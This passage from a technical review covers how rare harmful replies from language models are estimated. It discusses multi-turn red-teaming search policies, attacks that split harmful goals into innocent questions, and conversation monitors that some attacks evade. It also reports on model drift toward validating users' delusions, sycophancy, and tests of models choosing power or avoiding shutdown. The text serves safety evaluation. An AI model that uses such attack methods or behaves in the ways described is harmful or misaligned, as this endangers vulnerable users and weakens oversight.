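If a conversation with no harmful reply so far always has a 1 percent chance of producing one on the next turn, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 18 percent after 20 turns and 33 percent after 40. This trajectory risk also depends on the user, since a different person would lead the same model into different conversations.

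*TRACE* (2026) uses a simpler bound to argue that small risks can accumulate over a long conversation. Under this bound, trajectory risk can't exceed the sum of the average risks on each turn. Small risks can accumulate, but the bound gives only a maximum. Suppose that 1 percent of users get a harmful reply on every turn and the rest never get one. The average risk per turn and the trajectory risk are then both 1 percent, however long the conversations last. We need data on whole conversations to distinguish this case from one in which every user faces an independent 1 percent risk on each turn.

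Many conversations end before anything goes wrong, because the user leaves or the test reaches its turn limit. Statisticians call these cases censored. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) handles them with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which comes from medical research on survival:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − d_i/n_i), over all turns i up to t,

where n_i is the number of conversations still running without a failure just before turn i, and d_i is the number that fail on that turn. If 5 of 100 conversations fail on turn 1, 35 users then leave, and 6 of the remaining 60 conversations fail on turn 2, the estimated share that would survive both turns is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 percent. Counting 11 failures in 100 conversations would understate the risk. The estimator assumes that the users who left faced the same risk as those who stayed, which is doubtful if people leave because the replies are getting worse.

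*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies survival analysis to inconsistent answers rather than harmful ones. Among the quarter of conversations that drifted most, the median time to failure was 4.2 rounds. For conversations with little drift, the median is known only to be at least 7.8 rounds, because the tests stopped at about eight.

*TAF-MED* (2026), a three-turn test of medical conversations, reports a collapse rate, which is the share of conversations with a safe first reply that later receive an unsafe one.

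### Searching over several turns

In work at Google DeepMind, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, sorted the methods for finding failures into three families by how they use the target model:

- Prior knowledge: researchers or a language model write the test conversations without consulting the target model. The tests are the same for every target.
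- Offline interaction: a model learns from the target's replies to existing messages. Huang and colleagues trained a small model on 140,000 real chatbot conversations to work backward from a reply to the message that caused it.
- Online interaction: a search policy sends its own messages to the target model and learns from the replies, as in the reinforcement learning methods for single messages.

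EMBER extends online interaction to several turns. The policy reads the conversation so far and a description of the failure to look for. It writes a short strategy, such as "Challenge the answer", and then a message that applies it. The target model replies, and the policy writes its next message. When the exchange ends, the policy receives a reward if the failure occurred, and training updates the policy only on the text it wrote.

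In EMBER, the policy tries 32 messages at the first turn it generates and compares the reward from each with the group's average. It samples only one continuation on every later turn, because trying 32 continuations of each message would require 1,024 conversations on the next turn and 32,768 on the one after.

The separate strategy helps the policy explore such a large space. In one comparison, it raised the success rate from about 40 percent to almost 80 percent. Huang and colleagues also subtracted reward when consecutive messages shared too many word sequences, because without this penalty the policy sent the same message on every turn and the target model repeated its reply.

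Two of Huang and colleagues' three tasks concern ordinary reliability. The self-affirmation task tests whether a target model that has correctly answered a factual question will say it made a mistake when the user objects. Its 73 cases come from MT-Bench-101, a benchmark released in February 2024. The memory task tests whether the model later violates a preference the user stated early on, such as a dietary restriction. They selected its 20 cases from a second benchmark. The third task was to elicit harmful text, and online methods had the highest success rates there too.

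The table gives success rates in percent. "Fixed" means the benchmark's own messages, and "online" means the version of EMBER that writes two messages.

| Target model | Self-affirmation, fixed | Self-affirmation, online | Memory, fixed | Memory, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-v0.3-7B | 20.6 | 35.6 | 40.0 | 25.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 51.6 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | 42.0 | 35.0 | 20.0 |
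| Qwen3-14B | 0.0 | 43.8 | 5.0 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.4 | 20.6 | 5.0 | 16.2 |

For self-affirmation, both methods start from the same questions and the same correct answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the benchmark's objections never made the model give in, while the policy's did about half the time. The newer models had stopped giving in to objections worded like the benchmark's, most of which politely suggested another answer or asked whether the model was sure, but they still gave in to other objections.

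The policy learned to be blunter. Against Llama-3.1-8B, one version always told the target it was wrong and demanded that it acknowledge the mistake. An untrained model with the same instructions succeeded at most 2.7 percent of the time, so the instructions alone were not enough. But the scoring relied on phrases such as "I made a mistake", and some of the successes are shallow. In one, the target apologized and then repeated its correct answer with some confused qualifications.

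On the memory task, the fixed tests found more failures than the online method on three of the five models, even though fixed tests find few or no failures according to the study's abstract. These comparisons are imprecise, because with only 20 cases a single failure is 5 percent. The abstract's average success rates for online methods, 45 percent on self-affirmation and 19 percent on memory, match the averages from using the better version of EMBER for each model. The two-message version alone averages 39 percent on self-affirmation.

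Longer conversations contain more possible failures, but they were harder to search. When Huang and colleagues increased the number of messages the policy wrote from one to three, with Mistral as the target, the success rate fell. They suggest this is because it is hard to determine during training which message led to a success. The policy also tended to stop playing the user after two messages and start answering like an assistant.

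### Predicting when a conversation will fail

Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, try to predict harmful replies before they occur. Their system, RECAST, uses only the text of the conversation. After each turn, it converts the message and reply into a list of 1,024 numbers. One component tracks changes across recent turns, and another retrieves earlier material that the latest turn has made relevant again. A neural network combines their outputs and estimates the probability that the first failure will come in exactly one, two or three turns, with a fourth probability for later or never. RECAST issues a warning if the first three probabilities add up to more than a threshold.

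Lin and colleagues built a dataset of 10,000 conversations, half harmful and half benign. RECAST warned of 88.3 percent of failures before they happened, on average 2.41 turns ahead, and raised a false alarm in 12.3 percent of benign conversations. That average includes only the failures RECAST predicted. Counting each missed failure as zero turns of warning lowers the average to about 2.1 turns.

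A standard neural network of the same size, trained on the same data, warned of 87.4 percent of failures but raised false alarms in 17.9 percent of benign conversations. RECAST's design therefore mainly reduces false alarms. Its false-alarm rate rises from 5.3 percent in conversations of up to three turns to 19.3 percent in those of eight or more.

In real use, far fewer than half of conversations are harmful. If 1 in 1,000 were, these rates would produce about 140 warnings for every real failure predicted. The true number might be lower, because Lin and colleagues deliberately made their benign conversations resemble the harmful ones.

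The conversations were also artificial. The harmful ones came from three public collections of multi-turn attacks, in which an attacker splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking questions. A language model then added turns, many of them before the failure, and rewrote harmful conversations to produce the benign ones. The researchers therefore partly determined how many turns came before a failure, so a lead of 2.41 turns in this dataset is weak evidence of how much warning a real conversation would give.

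In another of their experiments, RECAST performed much worse outside the dataset. It monitored new attacks on three target models and ended any conversation that triggered a warning. The attacks' average success rate fell from 71.5 to 45.9 percent, so RECAST stopped only about 36 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Even for the two attack methods represented in its training data, it stopped only 41 percent, less than half of what one would expect from the 88.3 percent.

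### Ordinary long conversations

Long conversations can also go wrong when a user is in distress and has no hidden plan for RECAST to detect. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that updates improved safe responses in long test conversations by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. It doesn't give the rates before and after, so readers can't tell how often the model still responded unsafely in these tests. It also describes risks that only become clear across several separate chats, which a test of one conversation would miss.

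One proposed cause is persona drift, in which a model gradually moves away from the helpful assistant character that developers trained it to play. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found significant drift within eight rounds when a Llama 2 model talked to itself.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far three open-weight models drifted from their assistant character. They recorded each model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, as it played hundreds of characters and as it answered normally. The difference between the two averages is a direction, and a reply's position along it shows how assistant-like the model's internal state is. Other language models then played users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The target models stayed close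 to the assistant character when helping with code and writing, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

A model that has drifted from the assistant character can give harmful replies, but it doesn't always do so. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues had a model play one of 275 roles and then sent it a harmful request. The further the role had moved the model from the assistant character, the more often it complied, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. In one longer conversation, Llama 3.3 70B eventually endorsed a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same messages but kept the model's activations within the normal range, it recognized signs of serious distress.

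The length of the conversation may not cause this drift. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the model's position, but barely predicted how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message. If so, models drift in therapy-like conversations largely because users disclose more as the conversation goes on. An analyst could check this by sending the same emotional message at the start of a conversation and after 30 turns of small talk.

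*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organizations at different points in long coding sessions. Some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. The changes were mainly in the models' tone and how they described themselves, so they aren't direct evidence of harm. But they show that the limited drift Lu and colleagues saw in coding may not hold for much longer sessions or other models.

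### Tests with distressed users

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) used matched pairs of conversations that differed in whether the user had a delusional belief. A language model played 30 invented users, based on 40 reported cases of chatbots reinforcing delusions. Both versions of a conversation began with the same turns, and the user became more distressed over 16 turns. In the last four turns, the user expressed an intention to harm themselves or someone else.

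Models differed widely in how often they confirmed the user's delusion. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in fewer than 5 percent of turns, Llama-3.3-70B in 41 percent, and three smaller open models in 53 to 61 percent. One of the smaller models, OLMo-3-7B, urged the user to seek help at least once in the last four turns of 66 percent of conversations without a delusion, but only 22 percent of those with one. It still identified the user's distress when asked to assess it. How quickly the distress grew made no detectable difference.

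Models that had accepted the user's premises for many turns in a row were less likely to intervene in the delusional conversations (a correlation of −0.44). Aquilina and colleagues suggest that each unchallenged premise makes a later intervention harder. The correlation is consistent with errors compounding in this way, but a model that tends to agree with users would show the same pattern even if its earlier replies had no effect on later ones. Aquilina and colleagues propose a better test, freezing a conversation's history and generating new replies from it under different conditions.

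In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users with conditions such as depression, psychosis and mania. On average, concerning behavior increased with each turn. Individual conversations followed four patterns: some stayed safe, some worsened gradually, some went wrong soon after the first turn, and some got worse and then recovered. An average curve would hide the last group. The simulated users had instructions to provoke failures, so part of the increase may reflect their growing pressure rather than the length of the conversation.

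*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout et al., 2026) tested 25 models on conversations in which clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's messages. The models met 74.2 percent of the clinicians' weighted criteria in single-turn conversations and 68.5 percent in longer ones, nearly all of which had three turns. The two sets contain different scenarios, so length may not explain the gap. Most of the models' lost points were for leaving out help rather than giving harmful advice. In a separate set of 20 conversations, each about 40 turns long and designed to put pressure on one model, 18 contained at least one violation.

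### How realistic are simulated users?

Clinicians rated 80 percent of 488 exchanges with Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulated users as broadly plausible or genuine, and only 1 percent as clearly artificial. But these ratings don't show whether real people would behave the same way over ten turns, or how many would.

Comparisons with real customers are less favorable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers were too polite and wordy and gave all the relevant information at once. AI agents completed 63.6 percent of tasks with real people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated ones. *TRACER* (2026) reports that people recognized simulated customers partly because they gave too much information at once and lacked typos and unfinished sentences. Training on real dialogues reduced these signs. *SimulatorArena* (2025), however, argues that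 simulators given detailed user profiles can be an effective, cheap substitute for people when testing assistants.

Customer service is very different from a mental health crisis, and the errors could go in either direction. A cooperative simulator may never show the anger or confusion that causes a bad reply, which would make a model look too safe, while one instructed to provoke failures would make it look too dangerous. Simulators can also drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) notes that models tend to return to socially expected behavior as a conversation gets longer, so a simulated user may become more reasonable than the person it is supposed to represent.

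Data from real conversations would settle some of these questions, but the relevant conversations are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI chose its long test conversations because they were likely to cause failures, and it warns that error rates on its tests don't represent ordinary traffic. No study described here measures how trajectory risk grows with length in a representative sample of real conversations.

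### Choosing the length, the user and the unit of judgment

The test should last at least as long as the conversations it is meant to represent. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) allows up to 20 turns. Aquilina and colleagues used 16, which they acknowledge is far fewer than in the conversations in published case reports. Reporting the estimated survival at every turn lets readers compare tests of different lengths. When long simulations cost too much, the analyst can sample many replies to the last message of existing long conversations. This measures the query risk at that point but not how often users reach it.

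The best way to simulate the user depends on the question. Fixed messages make it easy to compare models, but they may stop making sense after an unexpected reply, so Rein and colleagues checked that their scripts stayed plausible. A simulated user can respond to what the model wrote, but two models will then face different conversations. A trained search policy is the best option for showing that a failure exists and the worst for estimating how common it is. Repeating part of the test with another simulator is worthwhile. When Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced both the simulated user and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score rose from 1.02 to 1.9 on a scale where 1 means no concerning behavior.

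Estimating the time to failure requires a verdict on every reply, which gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) marks a 20-turn conversation as harmful if any reply is flagged. Under that rule, a judge that wrongly flags 1 percent of safe replies would mark about 18 percent of safe conversations as harmful, if its errors were independent. People also find the task hard, and clinicians' labels for individual turns were too unreliable for Rein and colleagues to use.

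Judging the conversation as a whole avoids the repeated false alarms and can catch harm that no single reply contains, such as gradually encouraging a user to depend on the chatbot, but it doesn't show when the harm began. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the average score of the individual turns correlated at 0.87 with the score for the whole conversation, which leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained. Analysts with enough resources should judge both the individual replies and the whole conversation, give the judge of each reply the full history, and have people read the conversations where the two judgments disagree.

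## Estimating how often an input leads to a harmful reply

After a search finds an input that leads to a harmful reply, the next step is to estimate how often it does so. An input that leads to a harmful reply half the time calls for a very different response from a developer than one that does so once in a million tries.

### Plain repeated sampling

The simplest method is to send the same input n times and count the harmful replies. If k of them are harmful, the estimated query risk is k/n, which statisticians call a Monte Carlo estimate. It is correct on average, but any single estimate will be off by chance. For a small query risk r, the typical error as a fraction of r is

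relative error ≈ 1/√(nr).

If an analyst draws n samples at a query risk of r, the expected number of harmful replies is nr, so the precision of the estimate depends on how many harmful replies the analyst sees. A relative error of 10 percent requires about 100 harmful replies, or about a million samples when the query risk is 0.0001.

A small sample can't accurately estimate a probability as low as 0.0001. With 500 replies, the chance that none are harmful is (1 − 0.0001)^500, or about 95 percent, and the estimate is then zero. If any are harmful, the estimate is at least 0.002, which is 20 times the true value.

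If all n sampled replies are safe, the analyst can say with 95 percent confidence that the risk of a harmful reply is below about 3/n, which is 0.006 for 500 replies. Small counts also leave wide margins of error. Ten harmful replies in 10,000 are consistent with any risk from about 0.0005 to 0.0018.

The number of samples an analyst needs therefore depends on what they want to learn. Larsen found that a single reply matched the verdict from many samples 92.5 percent of the time, and recommends at least three replies per request. Three replies are often enough to learn what a model usually does, but at a query risk of 0.0001 they would miss the harm 99.97 percent of the time.

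### Results from 10,000 replies per request

Angell and colleagues tested five models on 313 harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful reply.

| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 replies at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

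For Olmo-3-7B, 0.3 percent is a single request and 17.9 percent is 56 requests. The increase comes from both the larger number of replies and the higher temperature in the second column. A single reply at temperature 1.0 would have been a better baseline. Judge errors could also raise the second figure, since a judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000 would flag 63 percent of safe requests at least once. Olmo-3-7B's 17.9 percent is much lower, which suggests that the judge's false-alarm rate was well below one in 10,000, at least on Olmo's replies.

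Some models also changed rank. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them after about 1,000 replies per request. This can happen when risk is spread across requests differently in the two models. For example, model A might have a query risk of 0.1 on 5 percent of requests, and model B a query risk of 0.001 on half of them, with both having no risk on the rest.

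| Replies per request | Requests where A fails at least once | Requests where B fails at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| 10,000 | 5.0% | 50.0% |

Model A is ten times as dangerous as Model B if each person asks once, but Model B is more dangerous if attackers can keep trying. A ranking that compares the models at only one number of replies can't show both facts.

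*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) offers a way to predict this kind of growth from a smaller test. It assumes that the risks of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The share of requests that still have no harmful reply after N attempts is then approximately

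[Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. If α is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in attempts cuts that share to a tenth. The formula has a built-in pessimism, because a Beta distribution gives no request a risk of exactly zero. It therefore predicts that every request will eventually fail.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of replies needed. The analyst samples replies from a proposal model q, a version of the target model that gives harmful replies more often, and then corrects the estimate for the difference between the two models.

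Query risk is the total probability of all the harmful replies:

r(x) = Σ p(y | x) h(x, y),

where p is the target model's probability, h is the judge's verdict and the sum runs over every possible reply y. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y | x) changes nothing:

r(x) = Σ q(y | x) · [p(y | x)/q(y | x)] · h(x, y).

The right side is an average over the proposal model's replies. The ratio in brackets is the weight of a reply, written w(y). The analyst draws n replies from q and calculates

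estimate = (1/n) Σ w(yᵢ) h(x, yᵢ).

If the proposal model produces a particular harmful reply 5,000 times as often as the target model does, that reply counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal model can produce every harmful reply that the target model can.

Suppose the proposal model gives a harmful reply half the time and every harmful reply has a weight of 0.0002. The average contribution per sample is then 0.5 × 0.0002 = 0.0001, which is the correct risk. Each sample contributes either 0.0002 or nothing, so the standard deviation of one sample is also 0.0001, the same size as the risk. With 500 samples, the relative error is 1/√500, or about 4.5 percent. Plain sampling would need about five million replies to reach the same relative error.

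The best proposal model would give only harmful replies, in the same relative proportions as the target model. Every weight would then equal r(x), so a single sample would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this model in practice, because its probabilities depend on the risk the analyst is trying to estimate.

Real weights vary, and they vary more for longer replies. The weight of a reply is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, so small differences compound. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5 percent at every token, always in the same direction, the weight of a 200-token reply differs from 1 by a factor of about 17,000.

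A more dangerous problem, which Yang and colleagues call under-coverage, occurs when the proposal model rarely produces some of the target model's failures. Suppose the target model fails in two ways, each with a probability of 0.00005. The proposal model fails in the first way half the time and in the second way once in 100,000 tries. A run of 500 samples will miss the second kind of failure 99.5 percent of the time and return about 0.00005, half the true risk. These runs will agree closely, so the estimate will look precise. In the rare run that includes the second failure, that reply has a weight of 5 and pushes the estimate to about 0.01, a hundred times too high. These rare overestimates offset the many underestimates, so the method is still correct on average.

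### Savings and limits

Angell and colleagues made their proposal models by modifying each target model to refuse less often. They blended in some of the target model's own token probabilities, which guarantees that the proposal model can produce anything the target model can. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the version whose estimates should vary least, then applied it to all 313.

With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates were close to those from 10,000 plain samples. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate risks of around 0.0001. That reduction is much smaller than in the worked example, where all the harmful replies had the same weight.

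The method also worked for ordinary questions. Angell and colleagues used 20 leading questions to test for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and 20 to test for hallucination (making up facts). Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

The evidence is weakest for the smallest risks. At a risk of 0.0001, the 10,000 reference samples contain one harmful reply on average, so the reference is very imprecise. The comparison also leaves out requests for which the reference found no harmful reply. The method can return much smaller estimates that plain sampling can't check, such as a risk of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on one request.

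Building the proposal models requires the target model's weights, so outside researchers can't use this method on a closed commercial model, though its developer can. The judge's errors carry over into the estimate. Angell and colleagues tested only single messages and models that don't write out their reasoning before answering. In a conversation, the weight is a product over all the model's replies, so it will tend to vary more with every turn, and the analyst also has to simulate the user.

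### Independent tests and other estimators

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested Angell's method against their own, which needs no proposal model. Weighted ensemble sampling draws every token from the target model but pauses several times while generating each batch of replies. At each pause, it groups similar unfinished replies, copies those in groups with few replies and drops some from groups with many. The copies share the weight of their group. If one of 100 unfinished replies is unusual, it has a weight of 0.01, and the method might replace it with ten copies with a weight of 0.001 each. The estimate is correct on average however the analyst forms the groups, but good groups make it more precise.

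The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests from three categories. Each method used 1,024 samples, and Liu and colleagues averaged five runs. The reference risk comes from 10,000 plain samples. The last column, which is not from their paper, gives the typical error expected from plain sampling with the same number of samples and runs.

| Category | Reference risk | Error, Angell's method | Error, weighted ensemble | Expected error, plain sampling |
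|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 31% | 14% | 9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 44% | 16% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 26% | 28% |

Neither method clearly beats plain sampling here, because the harmful replies aren't rare enough. At a risk of 3 percent, a thousand plain samples contain about 30 harmful replies. The test may also understate how well Angell's method works, because its proposal model seems poorly tuned. In the first two categories, that model's samples were harmful less often than the target model's own replies (2.3 against 2.6 percent, and 1.9 against 3.8 percent).

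Liu and colleagues also tested a rarer event, a toxic continuation of a children's story by a very small model. The reference probability was 0.0000124. Over 40 runs of 14,336 samples, one version of the weighted ensemble averaged 0.0000125, an error of 1 percent. But the standard deviation between runs was 0.0000207, larger than the probability itself. An average of 40 such runs would typically be off by about 26 percent, so the 1 percent error was partly luck. By their own measure, this version was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. By the same calculation, Angell's method was roughly 0.6 times as efficient as plain sampling on this task.

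A more lasting advantage of the weighted ensemble is that it can stay accurate when the definition of harm changes. A proposal model built for one definition may rarely produce replies that only a broader definition covers. In another story test, Liu and colleagues widened the definition after drawing the samples, which raised the true probability from 0.000044 to 0.000289. Angell's method, reusing the old samples, gave an estimate 58 percent too low, although its estimate under the original definition had been within 3 percent. The best versions of the weighted ensemble stayed within about 2 percent. Developers often revise their safety rules, and an analyst who used importance sampling should draw new samples when they do.

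Yang and colleagues estimated much smaller probabilities, down to one in a billion, for more than 300 events in two small models. They chose events whose probability they could establish independently, such as the appearance of certain tokens. For such events with probabilities below one in ten million, their form of importance sampling was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation needed to build the proposal model. They also measured the error that 95 percent of runs stayed within. With 128 samples per estimate, this error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. It is not yet known whether the method works as well for harmful advice, which can take countless forms. Yang and colleagues also note that Angell's method needs examples of the harmful behavior to start, which may be hard to get if the behavior is extremely rare.

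Plain sampling is a sensible first choice. An analyst can draw a few thousand replies to every input and stop there for any input whose replies contain enough failures for the precision required. Importance sampling makes more sense for the remaining inputs, provided that the analyst repeats it with a second proposal model. If the two estimates differ by much more than their stated errors, at least one of the proposal models is missing some of the failures.

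### From one input to a deployment

A deployed model receives many different inputs, so the analyst also has to combine their risks. Wu and Hilton (2024) earlier studied a simpler version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They drew random inputs from a defined distribution and estimated how often a particular token would be a small model's highest-scoring next token. A real deployment has both random inputs, the only source of randomness in their study, and the randomness in replies that query risk concerns.

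If the analyst only wants the average risk, repeated sampling is inefficient. Suppose the analyst draws N inputs from the input distribution and K replies to each. The variance of the estimated average is

Var(r)/N + E[r(1 − r)]/(NK),

where Var(r) is the variance of query risk between inputs. For a fixed total of NK replies, this is smallest when K is 1. It is better to send a million different inputs once each than to send 1,000 inputs 1,000 times. The repeated samples become useful when the analyst wants to know whether the risk comes from a few bad inputs or from all of them.

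That distinction matters most for rare inputs that a test is unlikely to include. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, try to predict failures on such inputs from a small test. They define three measures for n inputs x₁, …, xₙ from the input distribution:

- Worst-query risk is the highest query risk among the n inputs, max r(xᵢ).
- Behavior frequency is the share of inputs with a query risk above a threshold. If the threshold is the one that defines the acceptable region, this is the share of inputs that fall outside it.
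- Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful reply when the model answers each input once, 1 − (1 − r(x₁))(1 − r(x₂))…(1 − r(xₙ)).

These measures can differ greatly. If each of 100,000 inputs has a query risk of 0.00001, the worst-query risk is also 0.00001 and no input exceeds a threshold of 0.001. But the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful reply across all the inputs, is 63 percent.

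### Forecasting the highest risks

The forecast is based on how quickly query risk rises among the most dangerous test inputs. Let Q(n) be the query risk that one input in n reaches or exceeds. A test of 1,000 inputs gives rough estimates of Q(100) and Q(1,000), but a forecast for a deployment with 100,000 inputs requires an estimate of Q(100,000).

Jones and colleagues first convert each query risk into a score,

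ψ = −log(−log r),

using natural logarithms. The score rises with the risk and spreads out very small values, so that a risk of 10⁻⁶ has a score of −2.63 and a risk of 0.5 has a score of 0.37.

They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that insurers and hydrologists use to estimate the size of rare losses and floods. It shows that, under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three kinds of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong to the Gumbel kind. If S(ψ) is the share of inputs with a score above ψ, the logarithm of S is then nearly a straight line for high scores:

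log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative because higher scores are rarer. They find a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test.

To get the forecast, set S equal to 1/n. Its logarithm is −log n, so −log n = aψ + b, and solving for the score gives

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The equation printed in the paper has log n − b in place of log n + b, which is a sign error. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the correct form. Converting the score back into a risk gives

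−log Q(n) = exp((log n + b)/a) = C · n^(1/a), where C = exp(b/a).

Because a is negative, each tenfold increase in n divides −log Q by the same number.

Suppose 1 percent of test inputs have a risk of at least 10⁻⁶ and 0.1 percent have a risk of at least 10⁻⁴. The values of −log Q are then 13.8 and 9.2, so a tenfold increase in n divides −log Q by 1.5. Continuing this pattern gives the last two rows of the table.

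| One input in | −log Q | Query risk at or above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.0022 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 |

A deployment with 100,000 inputs should therefore include one that leads to a harmful reply about 1.7 percent of the time, although few of the 1,000 test inputs had a risk above 0.01 percent. The printed equation has a sign error and would give a risk of 99.6 percent instead.

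The same line gives the behavior frequency. To estimate how often inputs have a risk above 0.5, the analyst finds the n at which Q(n) is 0.5, here about 2.4 billion. For aggregate risk, the analyst simulates a deployment by drawing query risks at random, using the test results for common inputs and the fitted line for rare ones.

Small errors in the test lead to larger errors in the forecast. If the true risk at 1 in 1,000 were half or twice the assumed 0.0001, the forecast for 1 in 100,000 would be 0.006 or 0.039, respectively.

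### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 inputs for each of 19 requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. From as few as 100 inputs, they forecast the results for up to 90,000 others. For comparison, they also fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores, which is the same as assuming that −log r is log-normal. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

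| Measure | Extreme-value forecast | Log-normal forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency, from 100 test inputs | 0.84 | 3.31 |
| Behavior frequency, from 1,000 test inputs | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test inputs | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The extreme-value forecast was better on every measure but still imprecise. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72 percent of the forecasts of worst-query risk were within one order of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Accuracy improved with larger tests, and 86 percent of forecasts for 90,000 inputs based on 900 were within one order of magnitude.

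For safety, a forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high. The extreme-value method underestimated the worst-query risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal method.

In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues saved computation by calculating the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, or of a keyword within it, instead of query risk as defined here. These probabilities can be far below the true query risk because they leave out other wordings. The results show that the probability of a fixed sentence follows a predictable pattern, but a separate test is needed to find out whether the risk of any harmful reply does too.

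Jones and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, drawing 100 to 500 replies to each input and counting those that contained the keyword. The average error for worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude. When no test input had a risk above 0.5 but a deployment input did, the forecast predicted this 75 percent of the time. These results are encouraging, but with so few replies per input the experiment could only measure risks above roughly 1 in 500, which left much less room for large errors than in the main experiment. More efficient estimates of query risk would allow a better test, and Angell and colleagues propose using theirs for this purpose.

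The method also worked when the researchers varied the system prompt instead of the user's message. They wrote about 100,000 system prompts for different kinds of assistant and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions, some of which offered it a chance to gain power or avoid being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. A model's choice between two written options may not predict what it would do in an open-ended task.

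*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* notes that the pattern may reflect how harmfulness varies among the prompts in a dataset, rather than how a model's replies vary in one situation. The fitted line therefore describes the model and the inputs together, so an analyst can't apply it to a different set of users.

### When test and deployment inputs differ

The forecast assumes that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt to the model and people find new uses for it. They suggest building the test from past conversations or a small trial release, and updating the forecast as new inputs arrive.

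Even when test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, a small test can miss an entire kind of input. Schwarzer and Niekum show this with a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Specially optimized attacks make up 0.32 percent of the inputs. A test of 44 inputs has an 87 percent chance of including none of them, while a deployment of 891 inputs has a 94 percent chance of including at least one. A line fitted only to the milder inputs contains no information about the attacks.

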